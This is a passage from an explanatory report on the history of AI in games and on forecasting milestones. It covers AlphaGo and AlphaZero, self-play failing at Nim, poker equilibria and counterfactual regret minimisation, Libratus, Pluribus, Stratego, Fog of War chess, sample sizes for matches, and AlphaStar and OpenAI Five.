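The two scales give different results because a stone is worth more Elo points between strong players, who rarely waste an advantage. If four stones equal 1,300 points, each is worth about 325 at this level, or almost four years of average Elo progress. Steady progress in stones therefore means accelerating progress in Elo. Nobody could have known in advance that stones would be the better scale. The exact hit in 2016 was also partly luck, because the programs barely improved and then AlphaGo closed the gap all at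 once, rather than at one stone a year.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network assigns each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind first trained it to predict skilled humans' moves in games from an online Go server, then improved it through self-play. The value network estimates who will win from a position, the evaluation that programmers had been unable to write by hand.

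The policy network changes how the search spends its time. In the version of the formula that Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give for AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far and P is the probability from the policy network. Suppose the program has made 100 tries from a position. An untested move with a P of 0.2 gets a bonus of 2c, while one with a P of 0.001 gets 0.01c and may never receive a try. In effect the program considers only a few of its 250 legal moves.

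DeepMind then trained a program without human games. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, started from random play and used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions (World Economic Forum, *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, 2017). The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves its suggestions, which makes the next search better. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and Shin Jin-seo at 3800. AlphaZero used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

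AlphaZero's method led conventional chess programs only briefly. By August 2021, Stockfish 14, a conventional search program with a small neural network for evaluation, was rated 3555 on the main rating lists. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaZero's method, was rated 3336.

### A break in the trend, or more computing and money?

The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage, writing the day before the Lee Sedol match, thought much of the jump came from the resources behind AlphaGo. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), and Brundage could find no other Go program running on more than about 36 CPUs. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while individuals, pairs or small university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs.

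In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 with 48 CPUs and one GPU to well over 3000 with its largest cluster. Brundage extended that relationship to the longer thinking time of the coming match against Lee and projected a rating of about 3500, equal to Lee's. AlphaGo won. DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so the projection may have been right partly by accident, but it was far closer than the forecast from the yearly trend.

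By a rough calculation, greater computing power could explain four and a half to eight years of the 14-year miss. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs against Fan Hui. If each core counts as a CPU, AlphaGo had about 600 times as many. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing, so this difference would add about 680 points, or eight years of progress at 84 points a year. Compared with a rival on 36 CPUs, AlphaGo's advantage is about 375 points, or four and a half years. Including AlphaGo's GPUs would raise both figures.

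However, the older programs could not have used all that hardware. In experiments that Grace describes, Go programs gained about 100 points from each doubling of computing at first, then less and less. Spreading the work over a cluster also helped less than using one fast machine. Crazy Stone on 1,202 CPUs would probably still have lost to Lee. AlphaGo needed the networks to turn so much computing into strength. Ideas also seem to have mattered more in Go than in chess, since by Thompson and colleagues' figures computing explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings.

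Go programs would have adopted neural networks even without DeepMind. Facebook's program darkforest, built by one or two people, gained two or three dan grades within a few months by using them, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Beating the best humans might have taken a few years longer, but would be unlikely to have taken until 2030.

AlphaGo broke the yearly trend mainly because that trend described small teams with small computers. IBM had beaten the chess trend by two years, which was a mild warning that this could happen. Nobody had yet made an effort on IBM's scale in Go, so there was much more room for a jump. Brundage reports that about a year before AlphaGo's win, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. A forecaster could have made one prediction for the existing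 teams and another for a large laboratory joining in, then estimated how likely that was.

### Nim, a small game that self-play fails to learn

Nim is a children's game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of a few heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy since 1901. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim and found that it failed once the board had seven heaps. Their study first appeared in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

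To play perfectly, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. Here is the starting position with five heaps:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. If any column has an odd number, some move makes them all even, and that move wins. In this position, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

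Neural networks have great difficulty learning parity (whether a count is odd or even) from examples. They usually learn by picking up partial clues and refining them, but a network that has learned part of a parity rule does no better than one that has learned none of it. Someone who sees most of a Go board can make a decent guess about who is ahead, but someone who sees all but one heap in Nim may know nothing about who is winning, because the hidden heap can reverse the answer. Self-play makes this worse because early games are full of mistakes, so the program often labels winning positions as lost. A network that can't learn from those labels can't help the search produce better ones.

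Zhou and Riis could check the program against the correct answer in any position. The table shows how often its value network picked the right winner. Guessing would score 50%.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

Three of the possible first moves on the seven-heap board win. The trained program identified none of them after more than 4 million rounds of search, several times the number of positions in the whole game. Even with five heaps, it misjudged some positions. In one, its policy network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and 4 million rounds of search did not correct the mistake. The researchers also measured each program's Elo rating against earlier versions of itself. These ratings alone would have looked like normal progress, because they rose during training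 on all three boards, although the seven-heap program eventually stopped improving.

Two further experiments suggest that parity is the main cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis gave each player certain heaps and let them take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, which doesn't depend on parity, and the same program learned it within ten rounds of training. In the second, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every position of five-heap Nim. The tables were about twice as accurate as the policy network at choosing moves, but no better than the value network at predicting the winner, so this result only partly supports their explanation.

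Zhou and Riis used a small network and eight CPUs and did not try every design, and they do not claim that self-play can never master Nim. A different network might do better, and a programmer who knows the binary rule can write a perfect player in a few lines of code. But DeepMind did not have to give AlphaZero any such rule for Go, even though Go has about 10^166 times as many positions as seven-heap Nim.

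Ranking games' difficulty by their number of positions makes sense only for a particular method of playing them. Nim is trivial with arithmetic but hard for a network that learns from patterns. Programs that relied on hand-written evaluation played Go poorly, while networks play it well, and a search for threats solved go-moku. Before counting positions in an unfamiliar game, a forecaster could train a small network on finished games and test whether it predicts the winner from mid-game positions better than chance.

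## Poker, Stratego and other games with hidden information

The search methods that won at chess and Go rely on valuing each position by itself. That isn't possible when players hide cards or pieces from each other, so researchers needed different methods. Their programs beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, the top-ranked player of Fog of War chess in 2024 and the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer in 2025.

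### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either checks (bets nothing) or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by adding another chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

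Suppose the first player checks with a queen and the second player bets. The second player has either the king, which is always worth betting, or the jack, which makes the bet a bluff. Folding loses the first player 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If the second player never bluffs, the first player should fold, so the position is worth −1. If the second player bets with every jack, half the bets are bluffs, so calling breaks even and the position is worth 0. The queen and the bet are the same in both cases, so a program can't work out the position's value from them alone.

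The second player does best to bluff just often enough that the first player gains nothing by either calling or folding. If the second player bets a jack with probability b, this happens when

(2b − 2) / (1 + b) = −1,

which gives b = 1/3. One bet in four is then a bluff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes the equilibria of Kuhn poker. The second player always bets or calls with a king, bluffs with a jack a third of the time after a check, and calls with a queen a third of the time. The first player can choose any number α from 0 to 1/3, then bets with a jack with probability α and with a king with probability 3α. With a queen, the first player always checks, and calls a later bet with probability 1/3 + α.

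The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in all of these equilibria. The calculation is simplest when α is 0, which means the first player always checks. The six possible deals are equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the check | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Second player checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | Second player bets, first player folds | −1 |
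| Queen | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first player calls 1/3 of bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Second player bets, first player calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first player always calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Second player checks | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six deals gives −1/18.

In the same game, if the second player never bluffs but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium, the first player's best reply earns 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The difference, 1/9 of a chip per hand, is the exploitability of the second player's strategy. If the second player instead bluffs with every jack, the exploitability rises to 2/9. In a two-player game where one side's gains are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

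But equilibrium play doesn't win as much as possible from a weak opponent. If the first player uses the equilibrium with α = 1/3 but bluffs with every jack, an equilibrium opponent still wins only 1/18 of a chip per hand. An opponent who noticed the habit and always called with a queen would win 5/18. A forecast question should therefore specify whether the program must avoid losing to the best players or win the most from opponents of varying skill.

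### Counterfactual regret minimisation

An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet is in an information set with two members, since the opponent may have the jack or the king. The player has to use the same strategy in both. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) counts 12 information sets in the game and explains how a computer can find an equilibrium by playing against itself.

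The method relies on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different action. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player loses a dollar by playing rock against paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The rule for an action a in information set I is

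probability of a = R⁺(I, a) / (sum of R⁺(I, b) over all actions b),

where R⁺ is the total regret so far, or 0 if that total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them all with equal probability.

Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this rule throughout a game:

1. Give every action in each information set the same probability.
2. Calculate what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy, and subtract what the player's own current strategy earns there.
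3. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would allow the game to reach that point, and add it to the action's total regret.
4. Use the formula to set new probabilities.
5. Repeat many times, then return the average of all the strategies along the way.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the third step, which assumes that the player was trying to reach that information set.

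In the Kuhn poker example, the first player holds a queen and faces a bet after checking. At the start, the opponent bets half the time with either a jack or a king. Calling earns 0 on average and folding earns −1, so choosing at random earns −0.5 and the regret for calling is 0.5. The two possible deals each have a probability of 1/6, and the opponent bets in half of them, so the weight is 1/6 and the total regret for calling is 1/12. Folding has negative regret, so the first player calls every time in the next round. The opponent then loses 2 chips by bluffing with a jack, instead of 1 by checking, so the opponent's regret shifts towards checking. The strategies keep swinging like this, but in two-player games of this kind their average approaches a Nash equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot warn that people often expect the final strategy to approach it instead.

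In 2015 a University of Alberta team announced a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. They used 4,800 CPUs for 68 days to compute it.

### Libratus and no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the two-player game has 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^13 for limit hold'em. A computer can't go through them all even once, so their program Libratus combined three methods.

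Libratus first solved a simplified version of poker. It considered only certain bet sizes, because a $101 bet is hardly different from a $100 bet. It also grouped similar hands, reducing 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. Regret minimisation on this smaller game produced a "blueprint" strategy.

Second, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy during play, from the third betting round at the latest. A chess program can search from the current position and ignore the rest of the game. A poker program that did this would have to assume how the opponent had played so far in order to estimate their cards, and the opponent could profit by playing differently. Libratus avoided this by calculating its new strategy against an imaginary opponent who, with each possible hand, could either play on against that strategy or accept what the hand was worth under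 the blueprint. The new strategy had to leave the opponent no better off with any hand than the blueprint did. Brown and Sandholm proved that if each estimate of a hand's worth is off by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only the strategy for that part of the game.

Third, Libratus extended its blueprint during the competition, using the professionals' bets to decide which missing parts of the game to work out.

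The same research group's earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals in spring 2015. Communications of the ACM reports that Sandholm and his students scrapped it and started again. In January 2017 their new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, was $100.

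A forecaster who extended Claudico's results would have missed the effect of a complete redesign, which took less than two years.

### Three or more players

In a two-player game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears with a third player. For example, if several players each choose a point on a circle and want to be as far from the others as possible, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. But if each player picks a point from a different arrangement, they may end up close together, and no player can fix this alone.

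In games with more than two players, players can also help or harm each other. In three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards, the second player can shift winnings between the other two without gaining or losing anything on average. Brown and Sandholm chose two-player poker for Libratus partly because it rules out collusion and prevents a bad player's mistakes from making a mediocre player look good.

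Equilibria are also harder to compute in games with more players. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) still used three-player Kuhn poker as its test, with clearly bad moves removed. But a strategy can work well without a guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes a program that did well at three-player Kuhn poker using an equilibrium strategy.

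In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, winning an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five of them at a time. It learned a blueprint strategy through self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent. During play it searched only a few moves ahead, then let every player choose among four ways of continuing, so that it did not rely on opponents sticking to a single strategy. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025), Pluribus would not have been feasible without shortcuts that work only in poker.

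### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker, and it stays hidden for much longer. A poker hand ends after a few bets, but a Stratego player may keep a piece secret for hundreds of moves. DeepMind's DeepNash therefore did not use search.

Simple self-play often goes round in circles in games like this. One player learns to bluff, the other learns to call, the first stops bluffing, and so on. DeepNash's training method reduces this by penalising changes from a reference strategy. For a player's own moves, the adjusted reward is

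reward − η × ln(new probability of the move / reference probability),

with a matching bonus when the opponent strays from its own reference. If η is 0.2 and a player raises a move's probability from 1% to 50%, the penalty for choosing it is 0.2 × ln 50, or about 0.78. The penalty makes the players settle on a pair of strategies, which then becomes the new reference. In small games, repeating this process provably leads to a Nash equilibrium. In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate it.

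DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, over two weeks in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. In one game against a person, it used a scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong enemy piece as if the scout were the highest-ranking piece. The opponent tried to capture the scout with a spy and lost the spy.

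Ataraxos added search. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, its developers trained a second neural network, a belief network, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they had moved. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. It plays out candidate moves in each arrangement.
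3. It chooses a move according to how those continuations turned out.

The program never has to list all 10^33 possible arrangements. Its developers also reduced the circling in self-play by making large changes to the strategy early in training and small ones later.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Main training hardware | 1,024 specialised Google chips | 16 GPUs |
| Main training time | Two to three months | One week |
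| Belief network | None | Four GPUs for four days |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Best result against people | Third on Gravon | Beat Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss |

Ataraxos's developers estimated the cost of DeepNash at 2025 prices. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, its developers Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the cost of Ataraxos at "a few thousand dollars", and Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) gives $8,000 as the upper limit. Ataraxos used about 3,070 GPU-hours in total, so $8,000 would be about $2.60 per GPU-hour, which is plausible. Much of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics cards.

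Niemeijer had one advantage in the match conditions, because he knew that Ataraxos would use a fixed strategy throughout and he could look for weaknesses in it over 20 games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that the three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. Still, 20 games against one person are a much weaker test than training a program to beat Ataraxos. Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses at Go by training a program to beat KataGo.

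Zewe reports that the system also beat top human players at other strategy games with different rules, so its method is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of Stratego.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on chess.com 16–4 in about August 2024, but they didn't publish the work at ICLR, a major AI conference, until 2026. A forecasting question that closed between those dates could have resolved "no" even though Obscuro had already won.

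A player of this game often has to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. The number can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink again within a few moves. Earlier search methods also had to include positions that matter only because of what one player thinks the other player thinks, which can bring the total to 10^18. The comparable total for two-player hold'em is at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards.

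Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, then samples at most a few hundred for detailed study. It ignores a position if it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This shortcut has no general guarantee of safety, but it worked well in practice. Obscuro then builds a small game from the remaining positions, finds an approximate equilibrium with a form of regret minimisation, looks further ahead along promising lines, and repeats until its time is up.

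Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware and used Stockfish, a program for conventional chess, to evaluate positions. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the weakened version scored only 18% against the full one. It still scored 55% against the best previous program, so the new search also improved play. Forecasters should expect AI to master a hidden-information game sooner when a close relative already has a superhuman program that developers can reuse, as chess does here.

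### How many hands or games are enough

Luck decides most individual poker hands. Suppose a player's result varies from hand to hand with a standard deviation of σ big blinds, and the player's true edge is μ big blinds per hand. The average over n hands has a standard error of σ/√n. A common test requires an average at least two standard errors above zero. Setting μ = 2σ/√n gives

n = (2σ/μ)².

Libratus's match gives a rough value for σ. Libratus's developers reported the win as statistically significant at 99.98%, which corresponds to about 3.7 standard errors. Since its edge was 0.147 big blinds per hand, one standard error was about 0.04. Over 120,000 hands, that makes σ about 0.04 × √120,000, or 14 big blinds.

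| True edge per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| 0.147 big blinds (Libratus's margin) | 36,000 |
| 0.05 big blinds | 314,000 |
| 0.01 big blinds | 7.8 million |

Even at these lengths, a player with the stated edge passes the test only about half the time, because bad luck is as likely as good. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many hands.

Statistical corrections for lucky cards can reduce the number of hands a match needs. Pluribus's result had a standard error of 0.025 big blinds per hand after 10,000 hands, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of only 2.5 big blinds per hand, though some of the difference from two-player matches may come from having six players. Its winning margin was 1.9 standard errors. That is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better than the professionals, but narrowly falls short in a two-sided test. A question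 writer who asks for a "statistically significant" win should say which test applies.

Single tournaments are even less informative, including the World Series of Poker, a milestone that AI researchers have considered in surveys. In a field of 10,000, a program ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would win only one tournament in 1,000.

Fewer games are needed when the rules involve no dice or shuffled cards. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, σ is at most 0.5. Confirming that one player is stronger takes about 400 games if its true score is 55%, but about 11 if it is 80%. Obscuro's 16–4 win is therefore convincing, since two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, only 1.2% of the time.

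A milestone should not require a perfect record. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a player using an exact equilibrium strategy in Fog of War chess would occasionally lose to someone making random moves, because a lucky move can capture a king that the player had good reason to leave exposed.

### Bridge, mahjong, Diplomacy and the next forecasts

Four properties help predict how hard a hidden-information game will be for AI: how many possibilities it hides, how long they stay hidden, how many people play, and whether the players communicate.

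| Game | Hidden possibilities | Usually hidden for | Players | Communication | Notable AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | 1,225 opposing hands | One hand | 2 | None | Beat top professionals, 2017 |
| Six-player hold'em | About 10^15 combinations of hands | One hand | 6 | None | Beat professionals, 2019 |
| Fog of War chess | Often 10^6 positions, sometimes 10^9 | A few moves | 2 | None | Beat the top-ranked player, 2024 |
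| Stratego | Over 10^33 arrangements | Up to hundreds of moves | 2 | None | Beat a four-time world champion, 2025 |
| Mahjong | About 10^11 hands per opponent | One hand | 4 | None | Reached a high online rank, 2019 |
| Bridge | About 10^17 deals before bidding | One deal | 4, in pairs | Through bids | Beat champions at part of the game, 2022 |
| Diplomacy | Other players' plans | A turn or longer | 7 | Open negotiation | Top 10% in an online league, 2022 |

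The number of possibilities is a serious obstacle only to a program that has to go through them all. DeepMind (2022) explained that game tree search could not scale to Stratego, which was true of the methods then available. Three years later, Ataraxos searched before every move by sampling the possibilities. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a network could learn to guess the hidden information from the opponent's behaviour.

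Training may also need less specialised theory than researchers once thought. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes work in 2026 that questions the long-held assumption that game-theory algorithms are the best way to train networks for these games. Straka and colleagues trained an AI to master Generals.io, which also hides information, using ordinary self-play with rewards based only on winning or losing.

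Bridge players also have partners, to whom they describe their cards through bids, and the opponents are entitled to know what those bids mean. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. But the contest left out bidding and defence, and NooK and the champions each played one side's cards against the same computer opponents. To win at full bridge, a program would have to bid and defend too. Anyone writing a forecasting question about this should specify whether the program's partner is a person or another copy of the program.

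Mahjong has four independent players and a lot of luck. Microsoft's program Suphx reached the rank of 10 dan on the Japanese site Tenhou in 2019, above nearly all human players. The rank reflects very strong play over thousands of games, but it is a different milestone from beating a named group of top professionals in a match long enough to rule out luck.

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately, then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, though it did not face a field of the world's best players. Language models have improved greatly since then, so conversation should be much less of an obstacle. Judging whom to trust is harder to learn through self-play, because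 copies of one program may develop habits of cooperation that people don't share. Forecasters defining a Diplomacy milestone should also specify whether the human players know which opponent is the machine, since they could then agree to attack it first.

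## StarCraft, Dota and League of Legends

In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind and Blizzard announced a joint project on StarCraft II. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a strong professional two years later, and in April 2019 OpenAI's program beat the world champions at Dota 2. Neither laboratory later beat the best players under full rules with human-like vision, so forecasts that required this remained unfulfilled.

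### Why StarCraft came after Go

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources and command armies simultaneously, with no pauses to think. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, and loses when all their buildings are gone. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must send scouts to see what the opponent is building. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, compared with about 150 moves in Go.

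The choice of actions is also far larger than Go's 250 or so legal moves. A player picks a type of action, any group of units to carry it out, and a target. With 300 types of action, 50 units and a map of 256 × 256 points, there are

300 × 2^50 × 65,536 ≈ 2 × 10^22

possible commands. DeepMind's estimate of 10^26 is higher still.

Delayed rewards make it hard to learn by trial and error. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's developers, gives the example of attacking with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the enemy's defences, put up several buildings, produce the aircraft, research invisibility, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. Leaving out any step is worse than not trying the strategy at all, so a program that experiments at random will almost never discover that it works.

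Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that programs could beat beginners when the first StarCraft came out in 1998, but took about 21 years to reach a high professional level. When DeepMind released its research tools in August 2017, its learning program could not win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018).

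Public statements gave little warning of AlphaStar's first win against a professional. On 3 November 2018, someone asked the project's leader, Oriol Vinyals, whether people could play the program that day, and he said it was "still a bit early in the research". The win came less than six weeks later, and DeepMind kept it secret until 24 January 2019.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version, which learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

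The program then improved through reinforcement learning, but plain self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, as it does in Stratego. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares the game's units to rock, paper and scissors, because each type is strong against some units and weak against others. In a smaller test, a program trained by plain self-play had an Elo rating of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of one that also practised against its past versions. But it won only 46% of games on average against its hardest past version, compared with 71% for the other program.

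Playing every past version equally often prevents much of this forgetting, but wastes games on opponents that the program already beats. AlphaStar chose a past opponent B with probability

(1 − w_B)^p / (sum of (1 − w_C)^p over all past opponents C),

where w_B is AlphaStar's current win rate against B and p controls how strongly it prefers difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which AlphaStar beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

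DeepMind also trained "exploiters", programs meant to find weaknesses in the main ones. The adversaries that beat KataGo at Go had the same purpose, but AlphaStar's main programs kept training against their exploiters and could learn from each defeat. The group, which DeepMind called the league, had three main programs (one for each playable race) and nine exploiters. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, and DeepMind saved almost 900 versions in total.

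AlphaStar relied on human games throughout training. Reinforcement learning penalized it for straying too far from the network trained to imitate human players, and sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's opening. In the smaller test, a version trained without human data was rated 149, below the easiest built-in opponent at 418. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from random play, but the same approach failed in StarCraft.

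### The January 2019 matches

The version that DeepMind announced in January 2019 had trained for 14 days and played one race, Protoss, on one map. It won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays a different race, and then 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist who had apparently finished 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit.

Players soon argued about whether AlphaStar had won by being faster. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement, reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and attributed the wins to better decisions. But human players inflate their averages with repeated key presses that hardly affect the game.

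Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counted actions over five-second periods in the MaNa games and in 15 matches between professionals. The professionals were fastest outside combat, often exceeding 550 actions per minute while they held down a key or switched between groups of units. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and none clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar concentrated its actions in battles, where it reached almost 500 or more per minute in every win over MaNa, with no wasted actions.

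Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. His figures depend on his own judgment of which actions belonged to combat, but they are better evidence than DeepMind's averages, because a few seconds of precise control can decide a StarCraft battle and the game with it.

AlphaStar could also see more at once than a human player, who sees one screen's worth of the map in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see everything near its units at the same time. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat that version live on the day of the announcement by exploiting how poorly it handled its units.

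That single game does not show how much the camera mattered, because the new version had trained for only seven days. Programs with about that much training had lost 94% of their games to the ones that later beat MaNa. In a later test of programs trained only by imitation, adding the camera lowered the win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

### Grandmaster rank and its limits

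DeepMind addressed many of the complaints in the version of AlphaStar it tested that summer. This version used a camera, played all three races, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Because the game can count one of those actions as three, AlphaStar could still reach 792 actions per minute. In practice it averaged between 200 and 259, depending on its race, which was fewer than its human opponents averaged.

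AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European servers and reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with every race. It finished above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, but Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* noted that it had beaten "all but the very best humans". To check their method of calculating ratings, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's recent games and got 6,334, higher than any of AlphaStar's three ratings. Their formula for the probability of a win is approximately

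Φ((AlphaStar's rating − opponent's rating) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Implied chance of beating TLO |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These ratings come from only 30 final games with each race, and AlphaStar's opponents had no chance to practise against it. Korzekwa studied games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, and found mistakes that skilled people almost never make. For example, AlphaStar put up buildings that trapped its own units inside its base. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses.

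Fans reported that AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1 at Blizzard's convention in November 2019. Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, so the match was not a fair test of which was stronger.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 adds teamwork. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI trained its program, OpenAI Five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game. Each choice was among between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

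Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so each copy received almost the same information, plus a signal identifying its hero. All five had learned the same way of playing, which avoided much of the difficulty of cooperating with strangers.

OpenAI trained its program without human games. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The developers rewarded it for winning and for intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, that they chose using their knowledge of the game. They also wrote fixed rules for some tasks, including the order in which heroes bought equipment.

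Training ran for ten months because the game and the program kept changing. OpenAI developed a technique it called "surgery" to transfer what the old network had learned to a modified one, and used it more than twenty times. The developers needed it eight days before their most important match, when they moved the program to a new version of Dota 2.

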